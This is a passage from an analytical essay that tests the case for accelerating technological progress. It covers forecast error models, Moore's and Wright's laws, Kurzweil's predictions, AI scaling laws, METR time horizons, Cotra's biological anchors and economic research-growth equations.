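In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law a close second. A rule based on yearly instead of cumulative production did worse over short periods. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast erratically, a standard sign of overfitting, so they dropped it from the comparison.

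Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Nagy and colleagues also showed how quickly forecast errors grow. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error grows from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of about five. The true price could easily fall outside these ranges, since they cover only typical errors.

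Lafond and colleagues later compared the two rules on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law, because production had grown so steadily that knowing it added little. A forecaster who has to guess future production would lose some of that advantage. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Moore's law is simpler and about as good.

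### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around such a forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that nobody could have predicted:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

A forecast made this way can go wrong because shocks pile up, and because the forecaster has estimated the drift from a limited record. The expected squared error (in logarithms) has one term for each:

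squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the volatility, or the typical size of a yearly shock. *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if we knew the drift perfectly. The second comes from misjudging the drift and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, error in the estimated growth rate matters more than future shocks.

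Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted. Shocks tended to persist, so a bad year made another bad year more likely. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors matched the formula's predictions well.

Their figures for transistor prices can be used to make a ten-year forecast. The drift is −0.50 a year, the volatility is 0.24, and 38 years of prices give 37 yearly changes. A volatility of 0.24 means that the price ends up about 21 percent below where average progress would have put it in a typical good year, and about 27 percent above in a typical bad one.

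- The central forecast is a change of 10 × −0.50 = −5.0 in the logarithm, which is a 148-fold fall in price.
- The squared error is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73, so the typical error is 0.86.
- A 95 percent range is about two typical errors each way, which gives a fall of between 28-fold and 790-fold.
- Allowing for persistent shocks raises the typical error to 1.15 and widens the range to between 16-fold and 1,400-fold.

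Even a technology with four decades of rapid progress has a ten-year forecast range that spans a factor of almost 90. The chance of a thousandfold fall is about one in 20.

We can apply the same method to AI chips if we assume that their performance per dollar is as volatile as transistor prices were. The drift estimate depends only on the first and last points of a record, so Nvidia's P100 (2016) and GB300 (2025) can serve as a nine-year record. All three ranges below allow for persistent shocks.

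| Series | Average yearly change | Length of record | Central ten-year gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor price | −39% | 37 years | 148-fold | 16 to 1,400 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, from two chips | +49% | 9 years | 54-fold | 3 to 950 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, from sales data | +49% | 3 years | 54-fold | 1.1 to 2,600 |

Based on the nine-year record, a thousandfold gain in a decade is about as unlikely as a gain of only threefold. The volatility estimate could also be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies usually have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.32 for a technology improving as fast as AI chips. That would widen the nine-year range to roughly 1 to 2,500.

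DNA sequencing is the extreme case. Its price fell faster than any other in the data, but its volatility was 0.83. A ten-year forecast based on 13 annual figures has a 95 percent range that runs from a doubling of the cost to an almost 50-million-fold fall. The actual decline since 2011, about 13-fold per decade, is well inside that range, but the range is too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

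### Setbacks do not fade

The random walk matters for premise three because a forecaster who draws a straight line through a chart of log costs treats each deviation from it as temporary. In a random walk, a setback permanently shifts the expected path, as in Nelson and Plosser's account of American output.

Suppose transistor prices fail to fall for one year. In the simple model, every later price is then about 65 percent higher than it would have been, and every later milestone arrives a year late. With the persistence that Farmer and Lafond estimated, prices are likely to fall more slowly than usual the following year too, and the total delay is about 1.6 years. Some of that persistence may be an artefact, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes neighbouring years look more alike.

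A technology can still recover from a setback by luck. In the simple model, transistor prices have about a one in four chance of being back on or below their old path ten years later. An observer who saw that happen might well conclude that the old trend had resumed, when the technology had only had some good years. A few recoveries on a chart are therefore poor evidence for Kurzweil's claim that economies and technologies return to their earlier paths after setbacks.

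Most of Farmer and Lafond's series are too short to test directly whether shocks are permanent, but they provide indirect evidence. Forecasts that started from the latest cost were on average more accurate than forecasts from a fitted line, especially over short periods. This agrees with the finding that output usually stays below its old path after a banking crisis, and it supports the modest version of premise three, in which shocks cause level shifts.

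The model is less informative about changes in the growth rate, because it assumes a constant drift. Real changes of trend did occur in the data, though, and contributed to the forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. They also found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests that most growth rates were fairly stable. But there were signs that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts of more than 11 years. A formula calibrated on ordinary fluctuations is also little help in predicting the effects of a war that destroys the leading chip factories, since the record contains nothing like that.

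### The technologies that nobody plots

An obvious objection is that people collect data on technologies that got better. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. Those removed included crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster can make this selection only after seeing the data.

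The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of a solar module had fallen about 2,330-fold after inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity had generally doubled or tripled. A forecaster in 1958 could not have predicted this difference from any curve then available. For several decades afterward, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

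In reply, Farmer and Lafond say that they want to forecast technologies that are already improving, and for that purpose the selection is reasonable. Computing clearly belongs in that group because it has a long record of improvement. They also repeated their analysis on random halves of the data and got similar results, but this doesn't answer the objection because both halves come from the same selected set. Lafond and colleagues, who took their data from experience curves that other researchers had published, are more open about the problem and warn of "a strong sample bias".

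The sample is also unusual in that about three quarters of the 53 improving technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical and metal records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the oil crises. The typical technology in the set became about twice as cheap per decade, compared with 148 times for transistors. Exponential improvement may well be common, as Farmer and Lafond argue, but improvement nearly as fast as in computing is rare. Even if technologies in general improve exponentially, it does not follow that a new one will improve like computers.

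Selection also happens within a single technology, when researchers choose what to measure. Berleant and colleagues say they looked for a simple variable "that shows a useful trend". Launch mass had shown little or no change, and they settled on the lifespan of exploration spacecraft. Lifespan doubled every seven years overall, but every 17 years for NASA's craft since 1990. Someone could similarly argue that computing is still growing a thousandfold per decade by citing training compute and leaving out supercomputers.

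### Was the semiconductor record ever a clean exponential?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi goes further, arguing that Moore's law "never was valid" as a description of chips. His main complaints are about its changing definition and the evidence for it.

In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chip anyone could make. In the 1980s people began to quote a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the early 1990s they applied the same period to processor power, then to computing power at a fixed cost. Each version of Moore's law can look true if people can choose the data. In a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips fell below the trend line by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

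Moore's 1975 accounting also looks weaker on close reading. The factor of 100 that he credited to "cleverness" depends on a chip with about 64,000 components. The newest chip on his graph, a 16,384-bit memory, was plotted at about 32,000 components, which would reduce the factor to 50. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory came out in 1979.

Kurzweil's main reply, in 2003, was that disputes about the exact doubling time don't make the growth any less exponential, and that Tuomi's own figures still showed exponential growth. Moore's case supports him over a short period. Growth from one component in 1959 to 32,000 in 1975 is 15 doublings in 16 years, where Moore's rule predicted 16. According to *Moore on Moore*, a history of the forecasts, Moore checked his predictions again in 1995 and found that chips had followed the rate fairly accurately, though not precisely. He also denied ever having said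 that the doubling time was 18 months.

Tuomi's complaint has more force over longer periods, because the choice of doubling time then matters a great deal. *Moore's Law, past and future* puts the fastest growth of computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, so anyone who took their doubling time from those decades would have overestimated growth in the decades that followed. If people redefine the law whenever a measure falls behind, it can't fail, so it can't support a forecast either. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) describes this redefinition almost approvingly, calling Moore's law "a fluid idea" that takes new forms instead of ending.

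Tuomi and Kurzweil were partly addressing different questions. A random walk with drift allows for a steady average trend and large irregularities from year to year, and transistor prices had both. The record doesn't support treating the average rate as fixed. Tuomi argued that supply determined this rate because for decades the industry could sell almost anything it learned to make. If that is right, the trend depends on demand continuing to grow, as it would under Wright's law.

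### Kurzweil's own forecasts

Kurzweil committed himself to dates, so we can check them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This double exponential gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, his estimate of what it takes to reproduce the functions of a human brain. (He put a simulation of every connection at 10^19.)

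Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, is a fair test. It went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or about $1,000 in 2005 dollars, and Kurzweil published the formula in 2005. The comparison slightly favours him, because the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. The last column assumes improvement of 49 percent a year, the recent rate for AI chips.

| How we count a calculation | Peak speed of the card | Shortfall from 10^16 | Years needed to close the gap |
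|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 8.3 × 10^13 per second | about 120-fold | 12 |
| 8-bit operations | 6.6 × 10^14 per second | about 15-fold | 7 |

The prediction failed by either figure, though Kurzweil never specified how precise a calculation had to be. The 32-bit figure is probably closer to what he meant, since his historical data came from general-purpose computers. For this one milestone, a defender could reasonably say that a delay of 7 to 12 years is small for a forecast about the whole history of computing.

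The growth rate is the more serious problem. Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second for 2005. Growth from that figure to the RTX 4090 was about 62-fold per decade in 32-bit operations, or about 200-fold in 8-bit ones. The formula gives about 900-fold per decade over the same period and faster growth in every later decade, so the errors in its later dates are much larger. According to the formula, $1,000 will buy the computing power of all human brains together, 10^26 calculations per second, by about 2049. At 49 percent a year from the RTX 4090, that would happen around 2090.

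Kurzweil and outsiders differ widely on how accurate his other predictions were. In 2010 he judged that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to rate predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and published the results on LessWrong. The volunteers rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 as clearly false, a considerably worse result than for 2009. Such ratings are partly subjective because many of the predictions were vague. Many also concerned how people would use machines, which is harder to forecast than how fast the machines would run.

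### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts almost exactly exponential, slows as it approaches a ceiling, and then flattens. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage shortfall from pure exponential growth equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. The curve is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 10 percent below at 10 percent.

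The table compares unlimited yearly doubling with two S-curves that start at the same size and speed.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

By year 7 the low-ceiling curve is 11 percent below the exponential. If the quantity is as volatile as transistor prices, that gap is about half of one ordinary year's shock, so no statistical test could detect it. Three years later the quantity has reached half of its ceiling, and most of its growth is over. The data collected before year 7 fit all three columns equally well, so a forecaster with only those data would have no grounds for choosing between 970 and 32,768 in year 15.

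Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, and relies on a new technology taking over each time one levels off. But the current technology's curve doesn't show whether a successor will be ready.

The ceiling has to be estimated from something other than the trend itself, such as physics, engineering or budgets. A rough estimate is enough, because if a quantity doubles every year, a ceiling ten times higher than expected delays the slowdown by only 3.3 years. For AI computing, the limits on spending and on using fewer bits to represent each number are ceilings of this kind.

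## From computing power to useful results

Premise four depends on how much the results people want improve as computing power grows. In the fields where researchers have measured this, results improve far less than in proportion to computing power. If they improved in proportion, so that a thousand times more computing made weather forecasts or software a thousand times better, rapid change would follow almost automatically. For AI, the relationship depends heavily on how we measure the results.

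### Five fields that use a lot of computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power. The fourth column extrapolates this gain to a thousandfold increase, and the last shows how much of the variation in performance is associated with computing power.

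| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from 1,000 times | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 726 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 738 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 1°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true shape, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 20 points | 87% |
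| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | impossible, over 100% | 85% |

In all five fields, steady gains required exponentially more computing power. A chess programmer who gained 242 points by using ten times as much computing power would need another tenfold increase to gain 242 more.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement. This probably overstates hardware's contribution, because the fitted line also picks up the effect of anything else that rose alongside computing power and performance over the same years, above all better algorithms. They acknowledge that their figures include the algorithm changes needed to use the extra computing power. They also cite a study of algorithms in chess, which found that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at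 Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with a far more powerful machine.

The evidence that computing causes at least some improvement is better. Before buying a faster computer, the US weather agency NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the extra speed were useless.

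The data are thin in two of the fields. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing power used. The oil analysis covers only BP, because two other companies lacked sufficient data and a third had a success rate that jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent.

### What a thousandfold increase bought in weather forecasting

NOAA's average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Its computing power grew about 48 percent a year, or tenfold every six years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 18 years and makes the forecast one degree more accurate.

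We can also express the gain in days. With the same computer, the error of a five-day forecast is about one degree larger than that of a three-day forecast. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore makes a five-day forecast about as good as a three-day forecast used to be.

Weather models need so much computing because they divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each one affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes produces eight times as many. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. If their height had shrunk in proportion, that change alone would have required about 13,000 times as much computing. Forecasters would like to reach one kilometre, with more detail in each box, which would require another 2,000 times as much. Because small measurement errors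 grow quickly, they also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the computing by a further 50 to 100.

A gain of one degree or two days in weather forecasting may still be worth a lot. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to Americans, and two more days of warning could matter a great deal to a city in a hurricane's path. Their regressions measure accuracy, and the value of forecasts can grow quickly even when accuracy improves slowly.

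New methods can also change how much a given amount of computing achieves. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts started running an AI forecasting model. It reported that this model beat its physics-based one by up to 20 percent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The AI model learned from decades of weather records that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct, so it also depended on the earlier computing.

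### Scaling laws

Language models have an exchange rate of their own, the scaling law. To find it, researchers train a series of models with more and more computing and measure the loss of each one, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Some loss always remains because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls as a power law:

reducible loss = constant × (training compute)^(−α)

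Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that α was about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much training compute. Each thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to 1,000^(−0.154), or about 0.35, of its previous value.

The exponent varies with the training data and how researchers split text into pieces. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own experiments. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

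Researchers at Baidu reported power laws of this kind in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version for language models in 2020. Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which did better than a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Later work attributed the error in the 2020 advice partly to the small size of the models used in those experiments.

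### How much software efficiency adds

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100.

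They think much of the missing efficiency appears only at large scale. The biggest improvement came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, which compare all the pieces at once. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350 times from the switch to early transformers, and about 3,400 times from all the improvements together. These estimates are a very long extrapolation, because the models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

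Other researchers have used different data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests and estimated how much less training compute a model needed each year to reach a given score. Their central estimate is a factor of 6, with a range of 1 to 50, but they had suitable data on only three families of models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models instead of training them. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and, as far as possible, competition, they found that this cost fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, mostly for training.

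| Estimate | What needs less computing | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training a language model at the largest scale of its time, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a model to a fixed capability score | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model that reaches a fixed test score | 3 times |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) |

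Software gains multiply hardware gains. If training compute grows 5 times a year and software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, developers get the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year. Chips alone take about 17 years to give a thousandfold gain per dollar. If software also becomes 2.1 to 6 times as efficient each year, that gain takes three to six years. This is the strongest argument for premise one, because it doesn't require spending to grow.

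But that calculation assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate if developers stopped buying more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show why it might not. In the usual one, capability equals algorithm quality times training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 increases capability to 10,000. The paper compares this with an extreme alternative:

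capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

Capability again starts at 100, but better algorithms alone now leave it at 100 because the developer lacks the compute to use them. Real progress probably falls between the two formulas' predictions. The paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to train at large scale. If budgets stopped growing, developers might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

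Even the measured rate of software progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a modern model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year as training runs get larger, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

### Why the same progress can look steady or explosive

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, because most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. Ho and colleagues developed the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and assumed that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal.

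The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. This rise is linear, although training compute was growing fivefold each year. Someone looking only at the ECI could conclude that exponential growth in computing produces merely steady progress, as in weather forecasting.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of software and research tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A fitted curve gives the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50 percent time horizon, was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon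 doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023.

The two measures largely agree about the models. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict METR's time horizons fairly well from their own capability scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

On their scale, which uses smaller numbers than the published ECI, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of about 4 minutes and 180 minutes. Each 0.19 increase in score doubles the predicted time horizon, so if scores rise linearly over time, the predicted time horizon grows exponentially.

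*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a task has many steps, a model has the same small chance of failing at each one, and a single failure ruins the task. With the scaling exponent of 0.154, halving the error per step takes about 90 times as much compute.

| Training compute | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps completed half the time |
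|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 69 |
| 90 | 0.5% | 95% | 138 |
| 8,100 | 0.25% | 98% | 277 |

The success rate on the short task is already near its maximum and barely rises, while the length of task the model can manage keeps doubling. This simple calculation explains the shape of METR's trend but not its speed. Even if effective compute grows 15 times a year, the 90-fold increase needed for one doubling takes about 20 months, whereas METR's horizons have doubled every four to seven months. Developers have presumably also improved models in ways that a scaling law for text prediction leaves out, such as training them to notice and correct their mistakes.

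The chess result also depends on the scale used. Repeated tenfold increases in computing produce steady gains in Elo rating but exponential gains in the odds of winning, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A difference of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four.

The right scale depends on what people need. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. Her success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so better models eventually make little difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so each doubling of the time horizon is useful to him. In chess, more strength already adds little for most people, because a cheap phone can beat the world champion.

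Neither trend has been perfectly steady. Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 ECI points a year for models without extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, which fits METR's shorter recent doubling times and would be acceleration in the strict sense. But their method also detected acceleration in 38 percent of tests on artificial data that had none. Even if the speedup was real, a single increase doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

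METR's newest measurements are its least certain. In May 2026, it credited an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. A correction in March 2026 had already lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20 percent. The chart can therefore show that the best models have become much better at long tasks, but it can't show whether the doubling time changed during 2026.

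### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known AI forecast built on computing trends. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in four steps when someone could afford to train a model capable of transformative change.

1. She estimated how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. Her lowest comparison, or anchor, was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. Four anchors in between combined the size of the brain or the genome with estimates of how much training a model of that size needs. She weighted the six and allowed a 10 percent chance that none would be enough.
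2. She assumed that better software would halve the requirement every two to three years.
3. She assumed that computing per dollar would double every two and a half years.
4. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of a large country's output.

Comparing the compute required with the compute affordable in each year gave a median date of about 2050.

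In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. She now thought that AI could transform the world by automating AI research first, without matching people at everything, and that models might need less training on long tasks. In a published discussion in late 2023, she estimated that 99 percent of remote jobs would be automatable in about 13 years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, the other participants, estimated 4 and 40 years, respectively. All three knew the computing trends well, so the trends leave the timing largely uncertain.

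The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the method itself in 2021, arguing that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine needs because the two use computing so differently. Kokotajlo accepted more of the framework but thought Cotra gave too little weight to the lower estimates of the computing required. Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by allowing for partly capable AI to speed up research.

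Cotra's assumptions about growth look too slow so far.

| Quantity | Cotra's growth per year | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2.1 to 6 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.49 times |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 1.4 times after 2025 | 3.5 times |
| All three combined | about 2.3 to 2.6 times | about 11 to 31 times |

At recent rates, one year brings as much growth as two and a half to four years in her forecast. If this growth continues and her estimates of the compute required are about right, that is a strong reason to expect a date earlier than 2050.

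We can already test the lowest of those estimates. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times as many as a human brain performs while growing up, even without counting better software. Yet world output has not started growing ten times as fast. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent, so its failure does little damage to her forecast, but it is evidence against expecting transformation as soon as computers match the brain.

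Among her middle anchors, recent results also favour those that require less computing power. The others assume that a model must be trained on very long tasks, with feedback only at the end of each, before it can do them. But developers have trained models largely on predicting text and on much shorter exercises, and those models now complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours. Most of these tasks involve software, however, where a model can test its work by running it.

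The date when developers would reach the top anchor, 10^41 operations, depends heavily on future growth. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and software kept improving threefold, developers would reach 10^41 in about 2035. If the cost of training runs stopped rising in 2030, the date would be about 2039. If software also stopped improving in 2030, it would be about 2065. Spending limits affect the date less than software progress does, and software progress is also measured with the least certainty.

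### Do benchmarks overstate how useful AI is?

Sceptics can accept these measurements and still doubt that AI has become useful at the same rate. Benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check. Ho and colleagues warn that many lack realism and that some contain a lot of errors. In August 2025 METR described a test in which an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, attempted 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation.

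Higher scores have also cost more. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best models on a benchmark increases 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run. The association was much weaker for mathematics and programming.

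Useful work also requires reliability, and few employers would rely on someone who fails half the time. If a model has a constant chance of failing per hour of work and a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours, it can achieve 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take about 14 minutes or less.

A believer in the trend can reply that these problems mostly cause delays. The price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so an ability that is too expensive now may be cheap in a year or two. If time horizons on messy real work are a fifth as long as METR's, and both double every 131 days, performance on real work is only about ten months behind. At that rate, even the 99 percent horizon would grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours in a little over two years. Customers also seem to find the models useful, since Anthropic's revenue has grown several-fold in a year.

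I find this reply convincing for work that is easy to check, such as much of programming.

It is weaker where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad, because developers then have less to train on and the gap between test scores and real results could widen. No one has measured time horizons on such work long enough to know whether the gap is constant.

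## From faster technology to faster economic growth

Better tools can raise economic growth in two ways. People use them to produce more, and researchers use them to invent the next tools. Kurzweil's forecast relies mainly on the second, which he wrote out as equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Economists use a very similar equation, but they have tried to measure one number in it that Kurzweil assumed.

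### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil starts with *V*, the computing speed one dollar buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Here d*W*/d*t* is the knowledge gained per year, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Combining the two equations gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, and so does computing speed per dollar.

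This explains steady exponential growth but not the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil reported. To explain those, he added the resources devoted to computing, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), which itself grows exponentially. If *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is a double exponential:

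*W* = *W*₀ × exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) × (e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)]

If resources double every ten years, a four-year doubling time falls to about two years after one decade and about one year after two decades.

Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic formulas, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square or another power above one. He rejected them because matter and energy are apparently finite and because his data fitted a double exponential.

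In all these equations, a given amount of computing produces at least as much new knowledge later as it did earlier. Kurzweil called his first model conservative because inventions often multiply each other's benefits instead of adding to them. He did not allow for the possibility that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

### The economists' research equation

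In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that allows for both possibilities. In a common form, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *S*^λ × *A*^φ

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by *A* shows what happens to the growth rate:

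growth rate of *A* = δ × *S*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1)

The table shows how fast technology would be growing after it has improved a hundredfold, if research effort stays constant and technology initially grows 10 percent a year.

| φ | Growth rate after a hundredfold improvement | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | slowing |
| 1 | 10% a year | exponential |
| 1.5 | 100% a year | hyperbolic |

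Kurzweil's first model is the middle row. His second model keeps φ at 1, sets λ to 1 and lets *S* grow exponentially.

If φ is below 1, technology can still grow at a steady rate, but only if research effort keeps growing:

growth rate of *A* = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of *S*

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. A return of 2 means technology grows 2 percent for every 1 percent growth in research effort.

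AI could change this by doing the research itself, because effort would then rise as technology improves. If effort *S* rises in proportion to technology *A*, d*A*/d*t* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ + φ). Growth then accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, even when φ alone is well below 1. This condition is equivalent to a return to research above 1.

Fully automated research therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But if λ is 0.75 and φ is −1, progress slows even when machines do all the research, because each improvement makes the next one much harder.

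### Falling research productivity

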